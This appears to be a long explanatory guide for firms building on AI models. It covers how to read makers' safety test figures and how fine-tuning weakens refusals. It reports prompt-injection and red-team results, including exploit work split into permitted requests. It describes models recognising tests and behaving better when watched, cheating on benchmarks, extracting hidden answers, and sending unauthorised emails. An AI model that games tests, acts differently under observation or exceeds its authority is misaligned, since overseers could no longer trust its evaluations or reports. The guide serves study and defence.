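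The firm would find the single-message results much more reassuring. With no system prompt, 99.30% of Fable 5.1's answers to single messages about suicide and self-harm were harmless. Graders judged the conversations by a different standard, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but a patient in distress will probably send more than one message.

Anthropic ran the single-message tests in only seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. A clinic in Lisbon whose patients write in Portuguese would have no result for that language.

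The results also depend on what Anthropic counts as a failure. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a system prompt came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make injecting safer. A needle exchange might want its assistant to give that answer, but Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and flagged many answers like it, even though they discouraged drug use.

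The reported results of attacks also depend on Anthropic's judgement of what its policy allows. Testers at Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits, and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic found that in one of them the model had only identified and patched a flaw, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that the policy also permits. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 alone had produced none. That is a fair account of the model, but somebody defending a hospital's network would also want to know about the four sessions in which the two models together produced an exploit.

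### Before and after safeguards

Some safeguards pass requests to another model, as in the arrangement Anthropic tested with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5, launched in June 2026, also fell back on Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic. A firm building on Fable 5 was therefore building on two models and needed test results for both. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's reading of the 5.1 system card, reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. Testing only the main model would have missed all of these breaks.

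Safeguards can also reduce a model's performance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and paddo points out that the cybersecurity safeguards caused the loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The published score for Mythos would overstate the performance most customers get.

A builder needs to see attack success rates both with and without safeguards, because strong safeguards can hide a model's weakness. When Anthropic tested browsing for the Opus 4.6 card, it gave an attacker ten tries at each of 389 scenarios. With no safeguards and step-by-step reasoning off, the attacker succeeded in 49.36% of the scenarios against the older Sonnet 4.5 and 2.83% against Opus 4.6. With Anthropic's updated safeguards, the rates were 2.06% and 0.77%. Judged only by the rates with safeguards, the two models would look about equally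 hard to hijack.

The updated safeguards let slightly more through than the previous ones, which had held Opus 4.6 to 0.26%. The difference was three scenarios instead of one. Anthropic preferred the update because its false alarm rate in real traffic was 15 times lower. That is probably a good compromise for a shopping assistant. The clinic might accept more interruptions to get fewer leaks, but it can make that choice only if it controls the safeguards.

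Anthropic runs some of its headline tests without its production safeguards. For Opus 5.5, these included tests of malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents. The results give a builder a fair view of the model it is using, but they probably make Anthropic's own products look less safe than they are.

### A worked example: hijacking Opus 4.6

Suppose it is February 2026 and the clinic's firm wants to know how easily hidden instructions could hijack an assistant built on Opus 4.6. Newer models resist these attacks better, but the card is good to practise on because Anthropic separated the results by setting, number of tries and safeguards. These are the results for coding and for operating a computer through its screen, with step-by-step reasoning on:

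| Setting and attacker | Safeguards | Success on one try | Success within 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Operating a computer, earlier attacker | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Operating a computer, stronger attacker | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer, stronger attacker | On | 9.7% | 57.1% |

The computer-use rows apply if the assistant has to click through the calendar. If the calendar has a programming interface, neither setting fits well, and the firm should look at a separate benchmark of tool use that Gray Swan ran. Attackers with 100 tries succeeded on that benchmark 21.7% of the time with reasoning on and 14.8% with it off. Reasoning had the opposite effect on the computer-use test, where turning it off raised the success rate over 200 tries from 78.6% to 85.7%. A firm that turns off reasoning to get faster replies therefore also needs to check the results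 for that mode.

The length of a task can matter as much as the tools. OpenAI paused its internal use of a long-running model after a series of incidents, and concluded that a test is most useful when its tasks resemble real ones in kind and length. The clinic's bookings take a few minutes, so task length is less of a concern there than for an agent that works overnight.

#### From one try to two hundred

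The next thing to settle is how many tries an attacker will get. It is tempting to calculate this from the single-try rate. If every try had the same independent chance of success, 17.8%, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be:

1 − (1 − 0.178)^10 ≈ 86%

By the formula, success would be practically certain after 200 tries. But Anthropic measured only 78.6%, which is less than the formula gives for ten tries.

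The formula fails because some goals are harder for the attacker than others. Anthropic counted a goal as reached if at least one of the 200 tries worked. All of its 200-try figures for computer use are multiples of one fourteenth, so there were presumably 14 goals, of which the attacker reached 11. More tries don't help with a goal the attacker has already reached or can never reach.

A made-up mixture of goals reproduces both published figures. Suppose the attacker always succeeds at two of the 14 goals, succeeds 5.5% of the time at another nine, and never succeeds at the remaining three. The average success rate on one try is then:

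(2 × 100% + 9 × 5.5% + 3 × 0%) / 14 ≈ 17.8%

Within ten tries, the attacker reaches each of the nine harder goals with a probability of 1 − 0.945^10, or about 43%. Including the two easy goals, the attacker reaches an average of 5.9 of the 14 goals, or 42%. Within 200 tries, the attacker almost certainly reaches all nine harder goals, which brings the total to 11 of 14, or 78.6%.

Other mixtures fit equally well. If the attacker had the same chance at each of the 11 goals it could reach, the rate after ten tries would be 73%. So a firm that expects an attacker to try about ten times needs someone to measure its risk, because the firm can't work it out from the figures for one try and 200.

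The firm could limit the number of tries, for instance by locking a patient's account after three suspicious uploads. The single-try rate would then be a more reasonable guide than the 200-try rate, unless the attacker could open new accounts freely.

#### How good was the attacker?

Anthropic and Gray Swan replaced the attacker in the computer-use test with a stronger one because Opus 4.5, with reasoning on, had already reached 0% on the earlier test. Opus 4.6 also scored 0% against the earlier attacker, then 78.6% against the stronger one in the same setting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, was therefore not quite right to introduce these figures as the result of moving "that same attack" from coding to a graphical interface. The card doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would have done at coding against an equally improved attacker.

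The setting probably still matters. Opus 4.6 sometimes took too much initiative, and in rare cases did things like sending an email that nobody had authorised. Anthropic found that better instructions reduced this behaviour in coding but not when the model operated a computer through its screen, where it was also more likely to help with harmful tasks.

An attacker's strength depends partly on whether it can learn. A fixed test uses a list of prewritten attacks, while an adaptive test lets the attacker see what failed and try something else. Anthropic warns that fixed lists can be falsely reassuring, since a model may withstand every known attack and fail against a new one. Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark was closer to the fixed kind, and Gray Swan kept the scenarios secret even from Anthropic. Secrecy stops a maker from training on the test, but it also kept Anthropic from finding out why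 reasoning had made Opus 4.6 easier to hijack.

Here, as in its later tests, Anthropic expects real attackers to be less successful than the test attacker, which had specialised in Claude and worked in simple scenarios. A future attacker could still exceed 78.6%, because someone may build a better one, as Gray Swan had just done.

### When the model recognises the test

Even a test with the right setting and a good attacker can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, reports that Apollo, an outside testing organisation,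 found the same ability in Meta's Muse Spark, which named Apollo in its reasoning and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. An investigator with tools for reading this activity reviewed each transcript from the company's automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects recognition of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

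cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures are hard to use. Taken literally, they mean that recognising the test influenced Mythos 5.2 in more than two audits out of five. But cheema finds the system card's wording confusing even on that point, and complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without knowing the direction or the size of the effect, a builder can't correct the audit's results for it.

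Models may behave better when they think they are being tested, and some evidence supports this. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signals of recognizing a test, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots a suspicious one, in which case it would be just as suspicious of such a request in real use.

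*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more dramatic result. In a test environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it 34% of the time. When peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

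Peralice calls this finding very tentative. It came from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice had picked the wording most likely to show an effect. If it holds, it would explain another of peralice's observations. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on a set of such temptations, yet it still exploited flaws in an ordinary benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap. If the model is mainly better at noticing traps, its low cheating rate is weak evidence of how it will behave on real work.

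OpenAI found a gap in the other direction, with all six models it compared doing worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) looked at long tasks in which the models came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do.

Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that the task was a test, which made no significant difference. Telling a model the test's real purpose moved its score substantially in one direction, and giving it a false purpose moved the score substantially in the other. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

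This could happen at the clinic if the firm tests whether its assistant will leave a locked patient record alone. A model may look for a way round the lock if it treats this as a test of persistence, but will stop if it treats it as a test of obedience. The firm couldn't learn from either result how the assistant behaves in ordinary use, such as when a patient wants to move an appointment.

So there is no standard discount to apply to a maker's scores. peralice's result suggests that some scores are too good, while Hsu and Arnesen's suggests that others are too bad. A firm can reduce the problem in its own tests by making them look like ordinary work. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes this furthest, using real conversations with the identifying details removed to simulate the release of a new model. The clinic's firm could do something similar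 with its few thousand old booking conversations, subject to the patients' privacy.

### What other makers disclose

Most of these examples come from Anthropic because it publishes more of the necessary detail. Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared what three companies disclosed about prompt injection. Anthropic gave attack success rates for Opus 4.6 by setting and number of tries, with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but didn't break them down by setting or number of tries. Google called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet" and reported improvements over earlier models, but gave no absolute attack success rates.

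A builder should be careful not to penalize a company for publishing a bad number. A blank beside a figure of 78.6% means only that the builder has more to find out, though a reader may take it as a sign of greater safety. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of attacks by over 400 outside testers for the original GPT-5. That is a serious effort, but the clinic can't calculate a failure rate from hours of testing.

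Independent testers can supply some of what is missing from the maker's report. VentureBeat cites an evaluation by the testing company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. Results like these need the same scrutiny as the maker's. The independent evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found the answer depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR also believes the prompts used in a test can influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the published summary, so METR's evaluation was not fully independent.

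There is some official pressure for fuller reports. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government department that works on AI, is part of a series by an international network of public bodies. It asks evaluators to give readers enough information to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly. A customer can ask for the same information before signing a contract.

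### A checklist

Anthropic's engineers warn that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". A builder should be able to answer these questions before using a published figure in place of its own test. If an answer is missing or doesn't match the planned application, the builder should run that test itself.

1. What did the testers count as a failure, and would it be a failure in this application?
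2. Did the model have a system prompt, and will the application's prompt contain the same safety instructions?
3. Which safeguards were on, will the application have them, and what was the result without them?
4. Does the setting match, including the tools, the users' language, the length of conversations and whether the model reasons step by step?
5. How many tries did the attacker get, and does the percentage count tries or scenarios?
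6. Could the attacker adapt to this model, or did it work from a fixed list?
7. Did the model show signs of recognising the test, and did anyone measure how that changed its behaviour?

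## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the figures in the maker's report are for a different model from the one the builder now has. The clinic's firm might match every item on the checklist, including the system prompt and the number of tries, and still have this problem. How much it matters depends on how far fine-tuning changes a model's safety, which researchers have now measured on several hundred fine-tuned models.

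The firm supplies examples of messages and good replies, and the software adjusts the weights to make each reply more probable after its message. In symbols, training looks for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the original weights, and sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the system prompt, the user's message and the desired reply in example i. Nothing in this sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse a request for a bomb recipe. If the clinic's old conversations contain no such request, the training does nothing to protect the model's old way of answering it.

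Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that needs relatively little computing power. It trains a small set of extra numbers and adds them to the original weights.

### The first warning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first clearly demonstrated that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune without access to the weights. To measure safety, they collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories in the two companies' usage policies, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

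Both models became less safe even after training on ordinary data such as Alpaca and Dolly, which are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Qi and colleagues also showed that someone who sets out to remove a model's safeguards can do so quickly and cheaply. Harmless data did less damage, but the researchers worried about that damage because nobody would be looking for it. They imagined a school chatbot whose developer trusts the original safety training and doesn't notice that fine-tuning has weakened it.

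They suggested two possible causes. Neural networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Being helpful can also conflict with being harmless, so training a model on thousands of examples in which the assistant does what the user wants may push it towards always doing so. Either way, they concluded that even impeccable safety training would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

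### Newer models, and models in use

Those two models are now very old, and results from a laboratory experiment on them may not apply to the products people use. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models, including medical and legal ones already in wide use. A popular medical model may differ from its base in many ways, so they also compared open models with controlled adaptations of them, which makes it easier to attribute a change to the fine-tuning.

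Khan and colleagues used general safety benchmarks and ones specific to medicine and law. The changes after fine-tuning were large, and models frequently improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others. They conclude that testing the base model is not enough to manage the risks of what people build on it.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, varied the model and the training data separately. Their software library, SafeTune, let them fine-tune four small open models with the same recipe on up to five kinds of harmless data. They measured the average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests. These are the rates before fine-tuning and the changes after it, in percentage points:

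| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than they did before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on code barely changed Qwen3-4B's refusal rate but cut Llama-3.2-3B's from 78.1% to 13.6%. Which model lost more also depended on the data. The smaller Llama's refusal rate fell more than the larger one's after fine-tuning on legal data, but less after fine-tuning on medical data.

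The table shows that fine-tuning can change which model is safest. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B had the lowest refusal rate of the four. After training on code it had the highest, at 65.2%, followed by Llama-3.1-8B at 51.1%, Gemma at 47.2% and Llama-3.2-3B at 13.6%. A firm making a coding tool that chose Llama-3.2-3B over Qwen for its higher refusal rate would have ended up with a model that refused far less often. After training on maths, however, the four models kept their original order, so a firm making a maths tutor could have relied on the comparison between the base models.

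Small differences in the table may mean nothing, because each figure comes from a single training run with one set of LoRA settings. Fraser and colleagues (2025) found surprising variation in safety results after seemingly minor changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Such variation could easily explain the gap between −2.8 and −5.6, but hardly the one between −0.3 and −64.5. All four models are also small, like most of those in this research, so the results are weak evidence of how far the largest current models would drift.

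Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs. When they asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record, the model neither answered nor refused, but repeated a stock sentence about regulatory requirements. A firm that tested only the model's medical knowledge would have missed these changes, because the model's score on that test fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%.

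### Training on customers' messages

Choudhari and Singh ran the experiment closest to the clinic's in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned open chat models with up to eight billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages from booking support, then gave the models harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. On average, the original models gave a strong refusal 42.6% of the time. After fine-tuning, the figure was in single digits.

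The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal data. Models trained on those messages also gave harmful answers that leaked personal details, at rates of 10% or more. It isn't obvious why customers' details would weaken refusals, but the finding gives the clinic a reason besides privacy to remove them before training. The clinic would still have to test the model afterwards, because refusals also fell sharply in the models trained on cleaned messages.

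### Languages nobody tested

The clinic in Lisbon would fine-tune its model on Portuguese conversations. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 harmless examples in English, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned six small models on each version. Repeats and variations brought the total to 357 fine-tuned models. They tested each one on 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of its training data.

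After training on the Portuguese examples, Google's Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Models usually comply less often outside English to begin with, so the rate can still be fairly low after a fourfold rise. When tested in English, however, Gemma-3-4B generally complied less often after training in another language. A Lisbon firm that ran only the English test would probably have concluded its model had become safer.

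Other models behaved differently on the same data. Compliance often doubled in the smaller Gemma-3-1B after training in any language except Irish. Llama-3.2-3B complied more in English after every version of the training, but its compliance in the training language rose in only about half the cases. Hawkins and colleagues used fairly aggressive training settings, which could exaggerate the drift, though it also appeared with milder ones.

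Fine-tuning can also weaken safety in languages that aren't in the fine-tuning data, so testing only the languages that are isn't enough. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They gave it 291 harmful requests in each language and had a judge model flag the unsafe answers. The flagged share rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, with no detectable change in English. When they removed the Korean examples and repeated the fine-tuning, the Korean share was still about 18%. Refusals also fell by 9.3 points in Swahili, which was never in the fine-tuning data.

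The researchers then checked the judge by having three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model had written them. All three found a rise, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the one measured with the judge. A fourth reader, one of the researchers, could not detect a rise. The fine-tuned model's style may partly explain the judge's higher figure, because the judge also flagged 5.5 points more of the model's Korean answers to harmless questions. Other experiments that rely on a judge model may overstate the damage in the same way.

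### When fine-tuning improves safety

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. In the experiments by Hawkins and colleagues, the very small Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning in any language except Chinese. But it also complied with fewer harmless requests, and the researchers suspect that the training had simply damaged it.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from, for controlling a robot that attends to patients. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. According to the paper, medical training can preserve safety, but only if developers design it to.

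UltraMedical does badly on another test, however. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tests models on high-risk medical questions, and the rate of unsafe responses was 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 61.2 for the UltraMedical model built on it. A different medical fine-tune of the same Llama model reached only 4.8, so medical data alone can't explain the increase. The two findings about UltraMedical don't necessarily conflict, because answering a patient's question is a different task from controlling a robot, and the researchers may have used different versions. But a hospital that read only one of the papers would be misled about the other use.

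Fine-tuning can also have opposite effects on safety within one set of experiments. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) follows the side effects of fine-tuning in four settings. Ordinary fine-tuning worsened the behaviour the researchers tracked in three of the settings and improved it in the fourth. Training on code made a model better at Python but also increased its stereotype bias, and training on medical questions made models less truthful on a separate test.

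### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

A model's weights can be pictured as a single point in a space with one dimension for each weight. A model with three billion weights is a point in three billion dimensions, and fine-tuning moves the point. Many researchers think that refusals are sensitive to movement in only a few directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that damaging a particular 3% of a model's weights can make its safety collapse, while damaging a random 3% has a negligible effect.

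Fine-tuning on unrelated data ought to be safe if it moves the model's weights in a random direction. A random step in n dimensions has, on average, only d/n of its squared length in any given set of d directions. If refusals depended on 1,000 directions out of three billion, about one three-millionth of the step's squared length would be in those directions.

Nikkumbh and colleagues moved their model's weights by the same amount as fine-tuning had, but in random directions, and detected no rise in unsafe Korean answers (the changes were +0.3 and −0.3 points). Fine-tuning had produced a rise of 14.1 points in the same comparison. So the size of the change doesn't explain the damage, which must depend on the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights.

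#### Drift during training

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University in China fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions from Dolly. They also worked out which direction the weights move when a model learns from harmful answers, and which direction they move when it learns to prefer safe ones. At each step during fine-tuning, they measured how far the weights had moved in each direction.

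The model moved steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all in the safe one. At first, its safety score slipped only from about 5.0 to 4.0 as the distance in the harmful direction grew from 0 to 6.0. Then the movement slowed, but the score fell to below 1.0. Wang, Zhang and colleagues think the model starts inside a "safety basin", a region where some movement has little effect on its safety, and that its safety collapses once it leaves.

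If that is right, a firm can't extrapolate from a test partway through training. A model whose safety has declined only slightly may be near the edge of the basin, where a little more training would make it much less safe. Longer training isn't always worse, though. Hawkins and colleagues saw the strongest effects after one pass through the data and weaker ones after three.

#### Why training bends towards the sensitive directions

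The next thing to explain is why training on maths or recipes would head for the directions that affect refusals. Springer and colleagues argue that it needn't do so at the start. Suppose g is the gradient of the fine-tuning task, the direction in which the task's error rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, and after a short time t they have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) (∇g) g

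where ∇g describes how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. The term with t gives the initial heading. Even if this is at right angles to every sensitive direction, the term with t² may not be, in which case the path bends into them. A driver who sets off parallel to a cliff can still go over it if the road curves.

The distance moved in the sensitive directions then grows with the square of training time. Springer and colleagues also show that the loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, at least for small movements. The predicted minimum loss therefore grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16. To the firm this would look like a sudden failure, although the loss grows smoothly.

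Springer and colleagues argue that a developer can't keep a model's refusals intact just by finding the directions that matter to safety once and keeping the training out of them, because those directions shift as the weights change. Seth and colleagues cite other work that challenges the idea more directly, which found that changes for safety and changes for capability can't be cleanly split into different directions.

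The theory is only partly confirmed. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety as inevitable, but their proof applies only under certain conditions, including that the path bends towards the sensitive directions. Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate didn't change after maths training, which suggests that these conditions don't always hold or that the effect can be too small to matter. The researchers also measured how far each fine-tuning task moved a model into the sensitive directions. This measure mostly separated damaging datasets from mild ones when they trained all the weights, but not clearly when they used LoRA, the method a small firm is most likely to use.

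The theory also fits the Qwen3-8B experiment only in part. In both, safety falls slowly at first and then quickly. But Springer and colleagues expect movement into the sensitive directions to speed up early in training, whereas Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw fast movement at first and slower movement later. The two groups tracked different directions, so this difference doesn't refute either account, but the fourth-power law isn't yet reliable enough to plan a training schedule around.

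### Narrow training with broad effects

The models described so far mostly became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. In a well-known example from 2025, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

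Fine-tuning on bad advice can make a model harmful, as insecure code can. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice, then gave them 520 harmful requests. The answers were about as harmful as those of models trained on openly harmful material. Some researchers explain such results as a change of persona, in which the model learns to play a careless or malicious character and keeps playing it elsewhere. Springer and colleagues' explanation is that the bad advice moves the weights in the sensitive directions, and they see this as complementary to the persona explanation.

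The effect can be worse in models that also take images. Gulati and Raval, in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma-3-4B on harmful data from a narrow field. The model's misalignment score was 41.19 on text-only tests and 70.71 on tests that included images. The score also rose as they let LoRA train more extra weights. If the clinic's patients can upload photographs of letters, a text-only test might miss much of the misalignment.

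Good behaviour can spread too, as it did in Anthropic's experiments with ethical dilemmas, but not reliably. It is still hard to predict which lessons from fine-tuning will spread.

The clinic's old conversations could well contain some bad advice, such as a receptionist telling callers that chest pain was probably indigestion. The experiments don't show that a few such replies among thousands would do any harm, because their datasets consisted entirely of bad advice. But booking data can have odd effects of its own. Choudhari and Singh asked their models a set of philosophical questions that researchers use to look for emergent misalignment. The models' answers frequently returned to bookings, and models trained on personal data leaked customers' details in answers where they were irrelevant.

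### Safety built in during pretraining

Nearly all of these models learned to refuse in post-training, after pretraining had given them most of their knowledge. Post-training uses far less data and often changes the weights only modestly, which may help explain why later training can overwrite the refusals. Some researchers have therefore tried to make safety part of pretraining.

One such model is SafeLM, which has 1.7 billion weights. Its developers scored web pages for risk before training on them. They rephrased moderately unsafe pages as safer text with more context, and turned the worst into educational articles or dialogues in which an assistant refuses. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SafeLM with a model of the same size that had ordinary pretraining but the same safety post-training. The researchers fine-tuned both models on school maths problems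 and measured the attack success rate, averaged over four sets of harmful requests.

They also tried to pass SafeLM's safety on to the ordinary model through distillation. The ordinary model, the student, writes an answer to a prompt. For each word, SafeLM, the teacher, supplies its own probabilities, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Because the student writes the answers, training corrects the mistakes it makes itself. Training also includes ordinary instructions, so that the student stays useful.

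| Model | Attack success before maths training | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| Safety pretraining (SafeLM) | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
| Ordinary pretraining, with SafeLM as teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |

SafeLM kept nearly all of its safety, but it did little better than guessing on two of the four tests averaged in the last column. It scored 26.56% on one with four options per question and 21.13% on one with five. It may have withstood the maths training only because it was too weak to be of much use.

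The distilled student is good evidence against that objection. It was as capable as the ordinary model, and its attack success rate after the maths training was 5.16%, compared with the ordinary model's 14.16%. A second student, which learned from answers SafeLM had written instead of from corrections to its own, looked just as safe before fine-tuning (0.31%) but reached 15.47% afterwards. A builder who tested only before fine-tuning could not have told the two students apart.

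The benefit was smaller in larger models from another family. With SafeLM as teacher, Llama-3-8B reached 11.86% after fine-tuning, compared with 16.66% for the ordinary version. When Shang and colleagues replaced 20% or more of the maths data with harmful examples, the distilled student of SafeLM's own size was no safer than an ordinary one, while SafeLM itself remained much safer.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data leaves a model with less to reveal if its refusals fail. OpenAI did some of this for its gpt-oss models. Shang and colleagues examined Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers had removed hazardous biology from its training data. It scored 24.63% on a test of that knowledge before maths training and 25.19% after. They also examined a model that had learned the biology and then undergone "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove such knowledge. That model's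 score rose from 28.07% to 36.25%. Maths problems contain no biology, so the unlearning had presumably suppressed some of the knowledge without erasing it.

These results suggest that a builder who plans to fine-tune should prefer a model with safety built in during pretraining, if one is capable enough. Few such models are available for now, and Shang and colleagues had only one to use as a safety teacher. They also tested the language models' refusals mainly after fine-tuning on maths, the mildest of the five kinds of data that Seth and colleagues compared. Real booking messages like Choudhari and Singh's would be a much harder test.

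## Checking and repairing a fine-tuned model

Other people's experiments can warn the clinic's firm that fine-tuning might weaken its model, but not by how much, because drift depends on the particular model and data. Seth and colleagues argue that whoever does the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the damage and repair it. The firm needs a comparison of its own model before and after training, which it can make in seven steps:

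1. Run a set of safety tests on the base model.
2. Fine-tune the model, choosing the training settings by how well it does the job.
3. Run the same tests on the fine-tuned model with every other setting unchanged.
4. Run tests from the application's own field on both models.
5. Compare the two models' ability at the task and their over-refusal.
6. Repair anything important that got worse or was never good enough.
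7. Run everything again on the repaired model, with test requests that played no part in the repair.

The maker's published scores can't replace the first step, because they come from the maker's own set-up. Firms often compress a model's weights to fit it on cheaper hardware, and this setting is easy to overlook. When Nikkumbh and colleagues loaded their original model in a common compressed format, the share of its answers that the judge flagged as unsafe rose by 2.9 percentage points, with no fine-tuning. A firm that tested the original at full size and the fine-tuned version compressed would attribute that rise to the fine-tuning.

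General tests can also completely miss dangers specific to a field. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a medical version of Llama 2 complied with none of 100 general harmful requests but with 28.78% of harmful medical ones. The researchers found few standard tests for law or finance, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 2,000 candidate requests for each field and filtered them by hand, leaving 201 legal and 142 financial requests. The clinic's firm could do the same and ask a receptionist to remove requests no patient would send. Its list should include requests that would be harmless elsewhere, such as asking when a named patient is next due in.

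Over-refusal needs its own test because it can change while safety stays about the same, and tests that use only harmful requests would miss the change. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examined four public models built on Qwen3-1.7B. Their average safety score was 0.7 points better than the original model's, but on tests of over-refusal they accepted only 26.3% of harmless requests, compared with 46.4% for the original.

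### A loan assistant before and after

Seth and colleagues carried out most of this procedure on a model that assesses credit risk. They fine-tuned it on 1,035 loan decisions, then tested it on general harmful requests and on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending. They also recorded how often it gave a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, as a reason for a decision, and scored the quality of its decisions.

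| Stage | Refuses general harmful requests | Refuses unfair-lending prompts | Gives biased justifications | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After a weight patch | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| After a weight patch and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

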